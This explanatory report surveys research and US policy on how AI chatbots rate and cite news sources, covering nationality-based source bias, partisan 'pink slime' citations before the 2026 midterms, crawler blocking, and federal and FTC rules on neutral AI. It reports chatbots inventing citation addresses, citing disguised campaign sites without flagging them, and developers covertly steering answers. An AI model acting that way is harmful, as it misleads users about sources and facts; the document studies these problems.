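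Models can also judge a statement by its author's nationality, which has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, under ten descriptions of the author. Average agreement was above 90% when no author was given. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek, the Chinese model, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should support Beijing's position.

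### Loaded words and appeals to objectivity

Researchers can also leave out the source and change a word in the claim. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) replaced nouns in German claims with politically loaded alternatives, such as "mandatory contributions" for "social contributions". They kept the 930 of 3,677 pairs in which annotators thought the facts were unchanged, then asked six models whether each claim was true.

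Judgmental words, such as "dirt slingers" for coal power plants, affected the answers more than the political direction of the change did. Only a few models showed signs of political bias. An outlet's truth score could therefore depend on its tone as well as its facts, whatever its politics.

Two features of the study weaken that comparison. The annotation rules treated "government" and "puppet government" as factually equivalent, but "puppet" adds a claim, so a model may be right to become more doubtful. The political labels were also unreliable. Five annotators, most of them on the economic left, had low agreement about whether a change moved a claim left or right (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22). Noisy labels make an effect harder to detect, so the study may understate the influence of politics.

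Jakob and colleagues also added an instruction to evaluate each claim objectively and independently of political interpretation, but it did not reduce the bias. Khan and colleagues had similarly little success when they told models not to favour any source. But when Liao and Cao told their model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, the influence of the outlet's name fell by 89%. Telling a model what to rely on, as well as what to ignore, may help. The three studies used different models and tasks, though, and the 89% reduction comes from one small model, so a developer would have to test the instruction on the system it plans to use.

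### The case for a judge that can be tested

The best argument for using a model is that it can be tested this way. It can rate the same article afresh under the *Guardian*'s name and then the *Daily Mail*'s, because each query starts without any memory of the last one, whereas a person would remember the first reading. Germani and Spitale collected 192,000 ratings this way. No one has run a comparable test on NewsGuard's analysts or Wikipedia's editors, and they might do no better. When Loru and colleagues had 50 volunteers assess Italian outlets by a fixed procedure, the volunteers' verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. Researchers can also change how an open model makes its judgments. Liao and Cao found where in the network the judgment of credibility formed, and by adjusting it there they cut the influence of the name by 41%.

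These tests can show that a model is inconsistent, but a model could pass many of them while giving every conservative outlet the same undeserved low score, whatever the article. Finding that error would require counting the mistakes in the outlets' articles, as it would for NewsGuard's ratings.

The tests also require access to the system in use. Yang and Menczer cite leaked instructions suggesting that popular chatbots are told to weigh the credibility of sources, but the companies have not confirmed this, and it is unclear how the models apply any such instructions. A newspaper that suspected that a chatbot was rating it lower because of its name could run its own name-swapping experiment through a developer's API. Without the chatbot's full instructions, it couldn't be sure that it was testing the same system, and it would have to repeat the experiment when the company released a new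 model.

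## What chatbots cited before the 2026 US midterm elections

Because a model's stated opinion of an outlet is a poor guide to what a chatbot will cite, researchers also count the sources in chatbots' answers. The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 prompted several groups to do this at about the same time. A model's training ends well before polling day, so a chatbot has to search for almost anything current about a race, including who is on the ballot.

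In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 13% of US adults said they got news from chatbots, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). In Britain, 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 general election, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

### From a question to a citation

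The most detailed record of how chatbots found their sources comes from *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), which the newsletter Free Systems published nine days after the vote. Every day from October 17 to Election Day, Miyazaki and Thompson asked five AI models one simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model for each race and day. For each answer, they traced what the model searched for, which pages it found and which it cited.

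The question was open-ended, so each model had to infer whether a voter wanted policies, polls or voting instructions. The table shows how four of the models differed. GPT is the model family behind ChatGPT.

| Model | What it searched for | News outlet it used most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | AP |
| Claude | Polls in 30% of answers, candidates' positions in 6% | Yahoo |
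| Gemini | Candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | PBS |
| Grok | Candidates, issues and how to vote | *New York Times* |

Each search returned a list of pages, and the model read them and cited a handful. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to candidates' campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also relied on Wikipedia and polls.

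A voter who asked GPT was therefore more likely to see official voting information and the candidates' promises in their own words. A campaign site is the best source for what a candidate promises, but a bad one for whether the candidate kept earlier promises. A voter who asked Claude was more likely to learn who was ahead and what reporters had written, and less likely to get a link to the office that runs the election, though both answers could be accurate.

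Some models also cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, more often than any site that averages polls. Betting odds may predict the winner well, but a voter can't learn from them what either candidate would do in office.

Miyazaki and Thompson found that most pairs of models had less than 10% overlap in the sources they cited for the same question on the same day. Two answers with ten sources each would typically have had at most one in common. The models may differ less in what they read than this suggests, because Yahoo republishes other outlets' articles. GPT could cite a report on AP's site and Claude could cite the same report on Yahoo, and a count of websites would show no overlap. Some of the difference is also due to chance, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Still, with so little overlap, a complaint that "AI" favours one kind of source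 may be true of one company's product but not another's.

ChatGPT's use of official sites looks worse in earlier tests by States United, a non-profit that works on US elections. Its *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 answers about six states from late 2025 and early 2026. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. Wikipedia supplied 12.3% of the 3,481 links and was the main source for questions about candidates. These results don't contradict the later study, which covered a different question and measured the share of citations rather than the share of answers. Products also change quickly. Around February 2, midway through the States United study, Google's AI began replacing some written answers with bare lists of links, apparently more often for questions about elections.

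Asking a fixed question also misses how answers change when voters describe themselves. MIT's LLM Election Observatory is one of several projects that audited what models told voters in 2026, including how the answers varied with a voter's preferences. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes an earlier MIT study of the 2024 presidential election, in which adding details about a user's identity changed which issues models stressed, which traits they attributed to candidates and what they predicted exit polls would show. Some models shifted a lot and others were fairly stable. Answers also changed over time. Across the study's 16 million responses, models associated Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy" after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, though the researchers told Fortune (2025) that the replacement did not necessarily cause the shift.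 The study examined what models said, not what they cited, but a model that changes its emphasis for a self-described conservative may well run different searches too.

### Campaign material that looks like local news

Two investigations in the last weeks of the campaign found that chatbots often cited "pink slime" sites, the American nickname for partisan websites that look like independent local newspapers. Readers can see whose site it is when GPT cites a candidate's website, but this is much harder with pink slime sites.

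NewsGuard's analysts published the first in *Politico* magazine on September 25. They picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning pink slime sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues those sites had recently covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, usually along with other sources. In 7.7%, a pink slime site was the only source cited in the text of the answer, although the list at the end included others.

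The percentages are based on small numbers of answers. Seven chatbots gave 24 answers each, and 81 of the 168 answers cited a pink slime site. Only one of those 81 answers identified the source as partisan.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a pink slime site (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
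| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

With 24 answers, chance could easily move a figure near 50% by up to 20 percentage points, so the order of the chatbots in the middle of the table means little. The overall figure is more reliable, but it applies only to questions on subjects the sites had covered. Voters who asked more general questions would probably have seen these sites less often.

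NewsGuard sells source labels and its own chatbot, so it gains if people worry about this problem. But the public broadcaster NPR found much the same thing in a separate test, so NewsGuard's central finding has independent support.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises the NPR investigation, published on October 30. NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, and 19 of the answers, about half, cited at least one article from a single network of sites. When asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* claims to report on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, and its web code marks its pages as news articles, but all 16 stories it had published were about McCann.

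The *Beacon* is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a close House race. Each candidate is also the only subject of a second site, which publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for them. The digital security firm VisionHeight traced the ten sites to a group of 37 that promote candidates for federal, state and local office, mostly Democrats. NPR could not find out who runs them. Several groups it asked denied involvement or did not reply.

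In *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*, written for the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Smith (2026) concluded that voters may be getting "political pitches dressed up as local reporting". That is a fair description of the *Beacon*, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT prefers Democrats. A site with 16 stories about one candidate's policies gives a search system many pages that closely match questions about them. McCann may even have had the most detailed published plan. But ranking candidates by how much detail is online rewards whoever publishes the most, and a newspaper that covers every local race will rarely write 16 stories about one candidate's platform.

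Republicans use the same technique. In Alaska's Senate race, according to Novaknown, a group called American Independent Media was behind the *Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind the *Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, a real local outlet, reported this and had to explain that it had no connection with the *Alaska Independent*. Its report appeared on August 7, ten weeks after the *Alaska Independent* registered its website and less than three months before the election.

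That delay makes it hard to solve this with ratings, because a chatbot can cite a new site before anyone has rated it. A chatbot that used only approved sources might also miss the jail report, if nobody had rated the regional newspaper that published it. Telling users that a site has covered only one candidate would be less drastic, and a program could check the site's coverage without judging its politics.

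### Two opposite complaints

Conservatives have other reasons to think that chatbots favour the left. AMAC, a conservative organisation for older Americans, says that liberal non-profits give left-leaning outlets higher trust scores and that Google uses those scores in its search ranking. Outsiders can't confirm or rule this out without seeing Google's formula.

The evaluation company Forum AI tested whether the answers themselves were slanted. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health, foreign affairs and other subjects, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Biased answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes the study's claim that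 election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. Since only about 36% of those answers contained a factual error, at least 54% failed on other grounds, such as bias or choice of sources, which leave the evaluator much more room for judgment.

Critics on the left make the opposite complaint. In *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*, published in Pressing Issues, Jessica González argues that language models learn disproportionately from inaccurate and right-leaning sources. González helps lead Free Press, a progressive media-reform group (not the news site The Free Press). She relies on a report from PSG Consulting, which checked whether more than 150 websites allowed access to more than two dozen AI crawlers. Far-right sites were nearly 80% accessible, and centre-left ones less than 40%. Sites with very low ratings for factual reporting were about 90%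 accessible, compared with 50% for those with high ratings. The median centre-left outlet blocked all seven of the most important crawlers, while the median conservative or far-right outlet blocked none.

These findings are consistent with the earlier comparison of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, but they cover only which pages crawlers are allowed to collect, not what developers trained on or what chatbots cited. For example, a developer can buy a licence from a newspaper that blocks its crawler, or give a small site little weight.

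| Finding | What the researchers counted | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cited left-leaning pink slime sites three times as often (NewsGuard) | Answers citing each kind of site | Six sites on each side |
| Most models picked left-leaning or centrist outlets (Khan and colleagues) | Choices between articles on the same event | One article from each side |
| Three of four chatbots leaned left when biased (Forum AI) | Slant of answers, not of sources | The evaluators' idea of a neutral answer |
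| Far-right sites were about twice as accessible as centre-left ones (PSG Consulting) | Websites' rules for crawlers | Every website counts once |

González's complaint that the available sources lean right and AMAC's complaint that chatbots favour the left can both be correct, because the first concerns which sites crawlers can read and the second concerns which of those sites chatbots cite. Of 100 centre-left and 100 far-right websites, a typical crawler could read about 40 of the centre-left sites and 80 of the far-right ones on PSG's figures, so the available material would lean strongly to the right. If a chatbot then cited the two groups equally often, it would favour the left by citing each available centre-left site, on average, twice as often as each available far-right one.

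### What would a fair share be?

In Miyazaki and Thompson's study, none of the news outlets that the four models cited most is conservative. Whether that counts as bias depends on what share of citations conservative outlets should have, and people disagree about that.

A hypothetical country has 80 left-leaning outlets and 120 right-leaning ones. The left-leaning outlets have 60% of the readers. A rating company considers 60 of the left-leaning outlets and 20 of the right-leaning ones reliable. Of a chatbot's citations to these outlets, 60% are to left-leaning ones.

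| Baseline | Left-leaning share | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All outlets | 80 of 200, or 40% | Favours the left by 20 points |
| Audience | 60% | Favours neither side |
| Outlets rated reliable | 60 of 80, or 75% | Favours the right by 15 points |

Counting every outlet equally is simple, but anyone can change the baseline by setting up websites. If someone launched 37 left-leaning sites like the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, the left's share of outlets would rise from 40% to 49%. The chatbot's apparent bias would then fall from 20 points to 11 with no change in its citations.

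Audience share is harder to manipulate, and it reflects what people choose to read. But it favours outlets that are already large and doesn't measure accuracy. It also depends on whether a cable network's television viewers count as the audience for its website.

A reliability baseline suits people who mainly want accurate answers, but it includes the rater's mistakes. If the rating company in the example had wrongly failed 20 right-leaning outlets, the correct baseline would be 60 of 100, and the chatbot's apparent preference for the right would disappear. Conservatives who distrust the ratings will not accept this baseline, and they have some reason not to, since nobody has yet tested the main raters with a blind count of errors.

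The choice of baseline also matters in NewsGuard's audit. With six pink slime sites on each side, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, a ratio of about three to one. But the analysts note that the left-leaning sites posted far more often. If they published three times as many articles, the chatbots cited both sides about equally often per article. Voters would still have seen about three times as many answers citing left-leaning sites, so citations per article are better for judging the chatbots, and the count of answers is better for judging what voters saw.

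The list of pages that a model's search returned is the most useful baseline for the narrower question of whether the model favors one side. If 70% of those pages lean left and 70% of the citations do, the model has added no slant of its own, whether or not the search results were biased. Khan and colleagues' experiment used this kind of baseline.

### Why an outlet may be missing

Whether a chatbot cites an outlet depends in large part on factors unrelated to anyone's opinion of it. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined some of these factors in a February 2025 test, described in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Its researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original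 article in the first three results. The AI tools still gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries.

Blocking a crawler did not reliably keep a publisher's work out of chatbots' answers. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that barred its crawler. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News. A newspaper that blocks a crawler can therefore lose credit and visitors while chatbots still use its reporting. Republished copies may also explain Claude's frequent use of Yahoo in 2026, if some of the outlets Yahoo republishes block crawlers.

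Publishers' ability to block a chatbot depended on the company that made it. Microsoft's Copilot used the same crawler as its Bing search engine, so a newspaper could not block Copilot without also disappearing from Bing, and none of the 20 publishers blocked it. Google gave publishers a separate way to opt out of Gemini, and half of them used it. The names of Grok's crawlers were not public, so publishers could not list them in their robots.txt files. If that was still true in 2026, it could be one reason Grok could use the *New York Times* so much.

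The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, even though the magazine barred its crawler. Perplexity may have ignored the restriction or found the text quoted elsewhere.

Licensing deals did not reliably lead to accurate citations. *Time*, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. But ChatGPT recognised only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner also had a deal with OpenAI, and gave no link to it. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, despite Perplexity's partnership with the paper.

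The error rates from this test are out of date because AI companies have since replaced the tools. The researchers also ran each query only once. The causes they identified still matter because publishers continue to block crawlers. Anchor Change, a newsletter written by one of Forum AI's experts, argues that this leaves chatbots to find current political information on whatever sites remain open. That gives an advantage to anyone who floods the web with suitable material, including foreign governments. Forum AI found that about 15% of all answers in its study cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet.

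This explanation is plausible. If it is right, sites like the *Kalamazoo Beacon* should do well, since a site that exists to win votes has no reason to put up a paywall or block crawlers. But nobody has shown how much blocking contributes to the problem. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same chatbot's answers with and without access to the newspapers that now block it.

Good sources can also disappear. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, tested chatbots on election questions and found that many of the broken links in their answers pointed to government sources. Tech Policy Press (2026) connects this with the Trump administration's removal of publications on election security. Changing how a chatbot ranks or rates sources cannot restore a page that officials have deleted. But a broken link does not prove that a page once existed, because chatbots also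 invent addresses. In the Tow Center's test, Grok 3's answers to 200 prompts included 154 citations that led to error pages.

### Whether users check the links

Citations would do less harm if people opened them, because anyone who looked at the *Beacon*'s other stories could see within a minute that it covered only one candidate.

The best evidence on this comes from interviews. For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed people in the United States and India who followed the news and used a chatbot at least once a week. The interviewees shared their screens and described what they were doing. Many took links as a guarantee of accuracy, and few opened them every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". The researchers caution that the interviews cannot show how common such habits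 are in the wider population.

Interviewees typically glanced at the list of sources or hovered over a link to see which site it led to. That would catch a site with a notorious name, but the names of pink slime sites don't raise suspicion. Respected names can also mislead. The Tow Center's researchers quote a BBC report that found people are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even when the answer is wrong.

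Interviewees made more effort when the stakes were high, as with legal rights, or when an answer contradicted what they already believed. A Democrat in Kalamazoo who reads that the Democratic candidate has the best plan has little reason to be suspicious. Voters are therefore most likely to investigate the *Beacon* when it was unlikely to persuade them anyway.

The most common way to check a chatbot's answer was to ask a second chatbot. Most pairs of models in Miyazaki and Thompson's study shared few sources, so a second chatbot may give voters a wider range of sources than they expect. It is less useful against pink slime sites, because all seven chatbots NewsGuard tested cited them.

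Only one interviewee, an American, wondered how much each source had contributed to an answer, and suggested that a chatbot drawing 70% from Fox News and 30% from CNN should aim for an even split. A list of links doesn't show those percentages, and an even split is itself a baseline that doesn't account for which network has more viewers or makes fewer mistakes.

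## US federal rules on neutral and accurate AI

To counter AI systems that it considers ideologically biased, the Trump administration has told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". As a regulator, it has also proposed treating hidden ideological aims in any company's AI product as a way of deceiving consumers. Neither policy is mainly about how AI systems choose sources, but both could affect it.

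### What federal agencies may buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. It criticizes ideas including "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". It sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy.

The first is truth-seeking. A model must answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, and must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must also acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

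The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. A developer who publishes a slanted instruction is therefore in a better position than one who hides it.

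*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-26-04, turned the principles into purchasing instructions for federal agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. Agencies must write the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where feasible, add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. By March 11, 2026, they also had to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office extends it.

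Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. An agency can also ask for the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. It can ask which outputs the filters block, how the model did on tests of political bias, and what the vendor changed to comply with state or foreign law. Vendors are not required to supply a list of the outlets a chatbot favours, so an agency would probably learn of one only by asking for the system prompt or for the steps that affect "factuality and grounding".

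Each agency judges for itself whether a model complies, and can end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a problem. The memorandum sets no minimum test score, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same answers.

### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how one agency applies the memorandum. The department issued these instructions on May 8, about two months after the deadline. They cover purchases in which AI is a main part. They exclude office software with minor AI features and, for now, the contracts under which outside organisations run the national laboratories.

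The instructions include a clause for contractors to sign. In the truth-seeking part, contractors promise to use reasonable processes to keep answers factual. The first example given is the "use of curated data sources", so the department expects somebody to select sources. In the neutrality part, contractors promise that the system's default behaviour will not "systematically favor or disfavor" a party, an ideology or a point of view.

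The president's order forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgments. The department's clause is stricter in one respect because it also covers results. A contractor who chose sources only for their accuracy could satisfy the order and still breach the clause if those choices consistently disadvantaged one side's views.

Contractors must test for bias, where feasible with "prompt pairs", requests that differ only in their political side. They must test the system again every year and give notice before changing training data sources in ways likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. The clause names no outside party to judge compliance. If the department "reasonably determines" that a contractor has broken the clause, it sets a deadline for the contractor to fix the problem at no charge. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend part of the system or pursue termination.

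### The FTC's theory of deceptive steering

The FTC's proposal would apply to products sold to the public. In December 2025, Trump ordered the agency to explain how consumer law applies when a state requires companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement, which its commissioners had voted 2-0 to release for comment. The statement interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions.

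Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's summary, sets out the argument, which has four steps:

1. AI companies market their products as tools for solving problems. They thereby imply that the answers are the best they can produce within the limits of technology and resources.
2. Consumers therefore expect accuracy, unless a company tells them that the system has another aim.
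3. A company misleads them if it deliberately steers answers towards another aim without saying so. The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices".
4. The motive makes no difference. A company that steers its model to comply with a state law has still deceived its customers, so the state law is no defence.

The last step targets Colorado. As the FTC describes it, the state's AI law makes companies avoid outputs that could lead to a disparate impact, which is an outcome that disadvantages one protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The FTC argues that federal law overrides state laws that require deception.

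Honest mistakes, including false claims that models make up, would not break the law under this theory. The FTC's statement would not have the force of law. It would announce how the agency interprets Section 5, and a court could disagree.

A company could avoid the charge by changing what users expect. It would have to tell them that its system is designed to "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect". A general disclaimer in the terms of service would probably not be enough. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026), the disclosure has to be prominent and strong enough to counter any contrary impression from the company's marketing or the product's design. The FTC gives little guidance on what would meet that standard.

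The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

### The government's case

The administration wants public employees to have AI that is reliable and free of "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". That is reasonable for a buyer to want, and a buyer can set terms that a regulator could not impose on everyone.

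The government's case for protecting consumers rests on trust, because people ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships but cannot see the instructions behind the answers. The FTC thinks that state laws, public pressure and employees' own politics give companies a motive to alter answers without telling users. If a company advertises a truth-seeking assistant but secretly instructs it to distort the facts, it is not giving customers what it promised. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, calls this "a genuine consumer protection concern", although he thinks parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's established approach.

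Earlier experiments suggest that hidden steering would be easy. Civelli and colleagues made hate-speech filters partisan by assigning them personas, and Yang and Menczer reversed the lean in models' ratings of outlets by adding one sentence. A user who saw only the answers would be unlikely to notice either change.

The FTC has much weaker evidence about what consumers expect. It says consumers accept AI outputs without checking them over 90% of the time. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) traces this figure to a *Forbes* article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. People may skip such checks because they are busy, so the figure does not show that they believe the model is neutral. The FTC cites no survey that asked them whether they believe this.

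### The constitutional objection

Groups that often disagree about regulation filed comments, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the free-market Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, which also favors free markets. The ACLU, Cato and TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argue that the FTC cannot enforce a promise of accuracy without deciding which speech is accurate. They cite or echo the principle from *Moody v. NetChoice* that the government may not correct the balance of private expression.

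The FTC took a similar view in 2004, when activists asked it to investigate Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". Its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because the agency could not evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news. According to Szóka and colleagues, policing Anthropic's promise that Claude is "safe, accurate, and secure" would raise the same problem, since the FTC would have to determine "which theories are correct and which sources are reputable". They accept that the FTC could act if a chatbot recommended a product because of a hidden payment. That would be deceptive advertising, which the agency has long regulated.

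In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the proposal takes a side, because its examples of distortion are "equity" and the correction of historical injustices. A later administration could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines. Cato warns that a future FTC might decide that views affirming gender identity are the accurate ones. Cato also says the agency has already applied similar reasoning to the choice of news. In February 2026, the FTC warned Apple News that its selection of stories could deceive users.

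The critics disagree about Colorado's law. Cato agrees with the FTC that it would make companies change protected speech. The ACLU (2026) defends laws of this kind by separating speech from conduct. It argues that a developer's choice of which sources a chatbot may rely on is editorial, but that rejecting a job applicant or a tenant is conduct, and that discrimination law applies even if software makes the decision.

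The ACLU also disputes the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate, as does the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. The ACLU's example is a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted male candidates because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that error would improve the recommendations, so reducing bias does not always reduce accuracy, though it may in other cases.

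Requiring disclosure also raises a constitutional problem. American courts let the government require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a product. Szóka and colleagues say that the government can't make a company announce that its answers are not the best possible, because the company presumably believed its editorial choices improved them.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think courts might uphold narrower disclosure requirements, such as those covering a model's training sources, system prompt or results on standard tests. A company already has this information and can publish it without admitting to an ideology. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

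TechFreedom would rather rely on competition, since users can put the same question to several chatbots and compare the answers. Comparing answers is a good way to notice slanted wording, but it works less well for detecting bias in the choice of sources, because users still cannot see which outlets were left out of every answer.

### The technical objection

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object on technical grounds that a language model has no original, accurate state from which a developer could steer it away. In the first stage of training, they say, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge amount of text. In the strictest technical sense, it is "accurate" if it reproduces those patterns, including falsehoods that people often repeat. The resulting model can behave strangely and is unsuited to many tasks, so developers train it further to answer questions and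 take turns in a conversation, partly by collecting people's preferences between answers. Human judgment enters at every step, so there is no unaltered version to restore. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how developers build these systems.

This description of how models work is sound, and it undermines the phrase "truthful outputs of AI models" in the president's order to the FTC, which suggests that a model's answers are true until a state interferes with them. But some claims of deception would still hold. If a developer secretly trained a chatbot to name the wrong winner of an election, the chatbot would mislead users even if it had never been neutral.

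The objection is strongest where there is no single right answer, such as when a chatbot has found a thousand relevant pages and can read only ten. The chatbot has to rank them somehow. Ranking by date, popularity or reliability would favour different outlets, and none of these is the natural default.

The constitutional and technical objections could each succeed without the other. Even with a perfect measure of accuracy, the FTC would still be using it to police speech. The constitutional objection is weaker against M-26-04 because the government has more freedom over what it buys. Public Knowledge and its co-authors concede that the order "may well be permissible" for government purchasing. The technical objection applies to M-26-04 in full, since an official at the Energy Department still has to decide what a neutral default looks like.

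### A chatbot that ranks low-rated outlets last

Suppose a company sells the same chatbot to the public and to federal agencies. After each search, the chatbot moves pages from outlets with NewsGuard scores below 60 to the end of the list, then reads the first 12. A search about abuse in county jails returns one page from each of 20 outlets, ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning. Two of the left-leaning outlets and six of the right-leaning ones score below 60, so the chatbot reads eight pages from left-leaning outlets and four from right-leaning ones.

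The regional newspaper's jail report is among the eight it does not read, because the newspaper scores 55. NewsGuard deducted 45 points for how the newspaper handles corrections and opinion, discloses its ownership and labels adverts, and for its failure to say who is in charge. NewsGuard did not fault it for false content, irresponsible sourcing or deceptive headlines.

| | M-26-04 | Energy Department clause | FTC proposal |
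|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments | Systematically favouring or disfavouring a viewpoint by default | Steering answers away from what users reasonably expect, without telling them |
| What excuses it | The user asked for the judgment or can readily see it | The user explicitly asked for a perspective | A clear and prominent disclosure |
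| Who judges first | The agency buying the model | The department | The FTC |

The company could defend the ranking as truth-seeking. A model can acknowledge gaps in "reliable information" only if somebody has decided which information is reliable, and the order does not specify who should. The Energy Department even asks for curated sources. But the chatbot has ignored an accurate report because of faults that have little to do with its accuracy. The principle requires truthful *answers*, and the text does not specify whether a rule that helps on average is good enough when it makes one answer worse.

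Whether the ranking is an ideological judgment depends on which text applies. Under M-26-04, the company could say it meant to select for reliability and the 8-to-4 split was a side effect. If an official still found the rule ideological, the company could point out that it had published the rule. But the memorandum does not define "readily accessible", so it is unclear whether a line on a help page would count. The Energy Department's clause offers less protection, because an unintended disadvantage could still be systematic and publishing a rule is not an excuse. However, a rule about outlets may not be a rule about viewpoints, and the clause has no test for telling them apart. The FTC's order on Omnicom treated judgments about accuracy and journalistic standards as political viewpoints. An agency that used that definition could find against the company without examining any answers, but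 M-26-04 does not adopt it.

Under the FTC's proposal, much would depend on what the company had told its customers. Users would expect some ranking of this kind if the company had advertised answers from trusted sources, but they might not if it had advertised "unfiltered answers", as xAI does for Grok. The FTC admits in a footnote that the line between bias and neutrality may be hard to draw, but it treats "forcing an AI system to prioritize a singular ideological objective over all else" as bias. A ranking that also considers relevance and date does not obviously do that. However, the FTC's main argument is broader and covers any undisclosed aim that users would not expect.

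The company could add a sentence under each answer saying that sources with NewsGuard scores below 60 are listed last. This factual statement is close to the disclosures that the digital-rights groups might accept. It may not satisfy the FTC, which wants a company to make clear that it is putting another aim ahead of what users want. The company would deny doing so, because it thinks users want reliable sources.

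Neither federal policy specifies which outlets a developer should use or avoid, whereas China's standard caps the share of prohibited content in a training source. The federal approach gives companies more freedom but leaves them less certain whether an official will later object.

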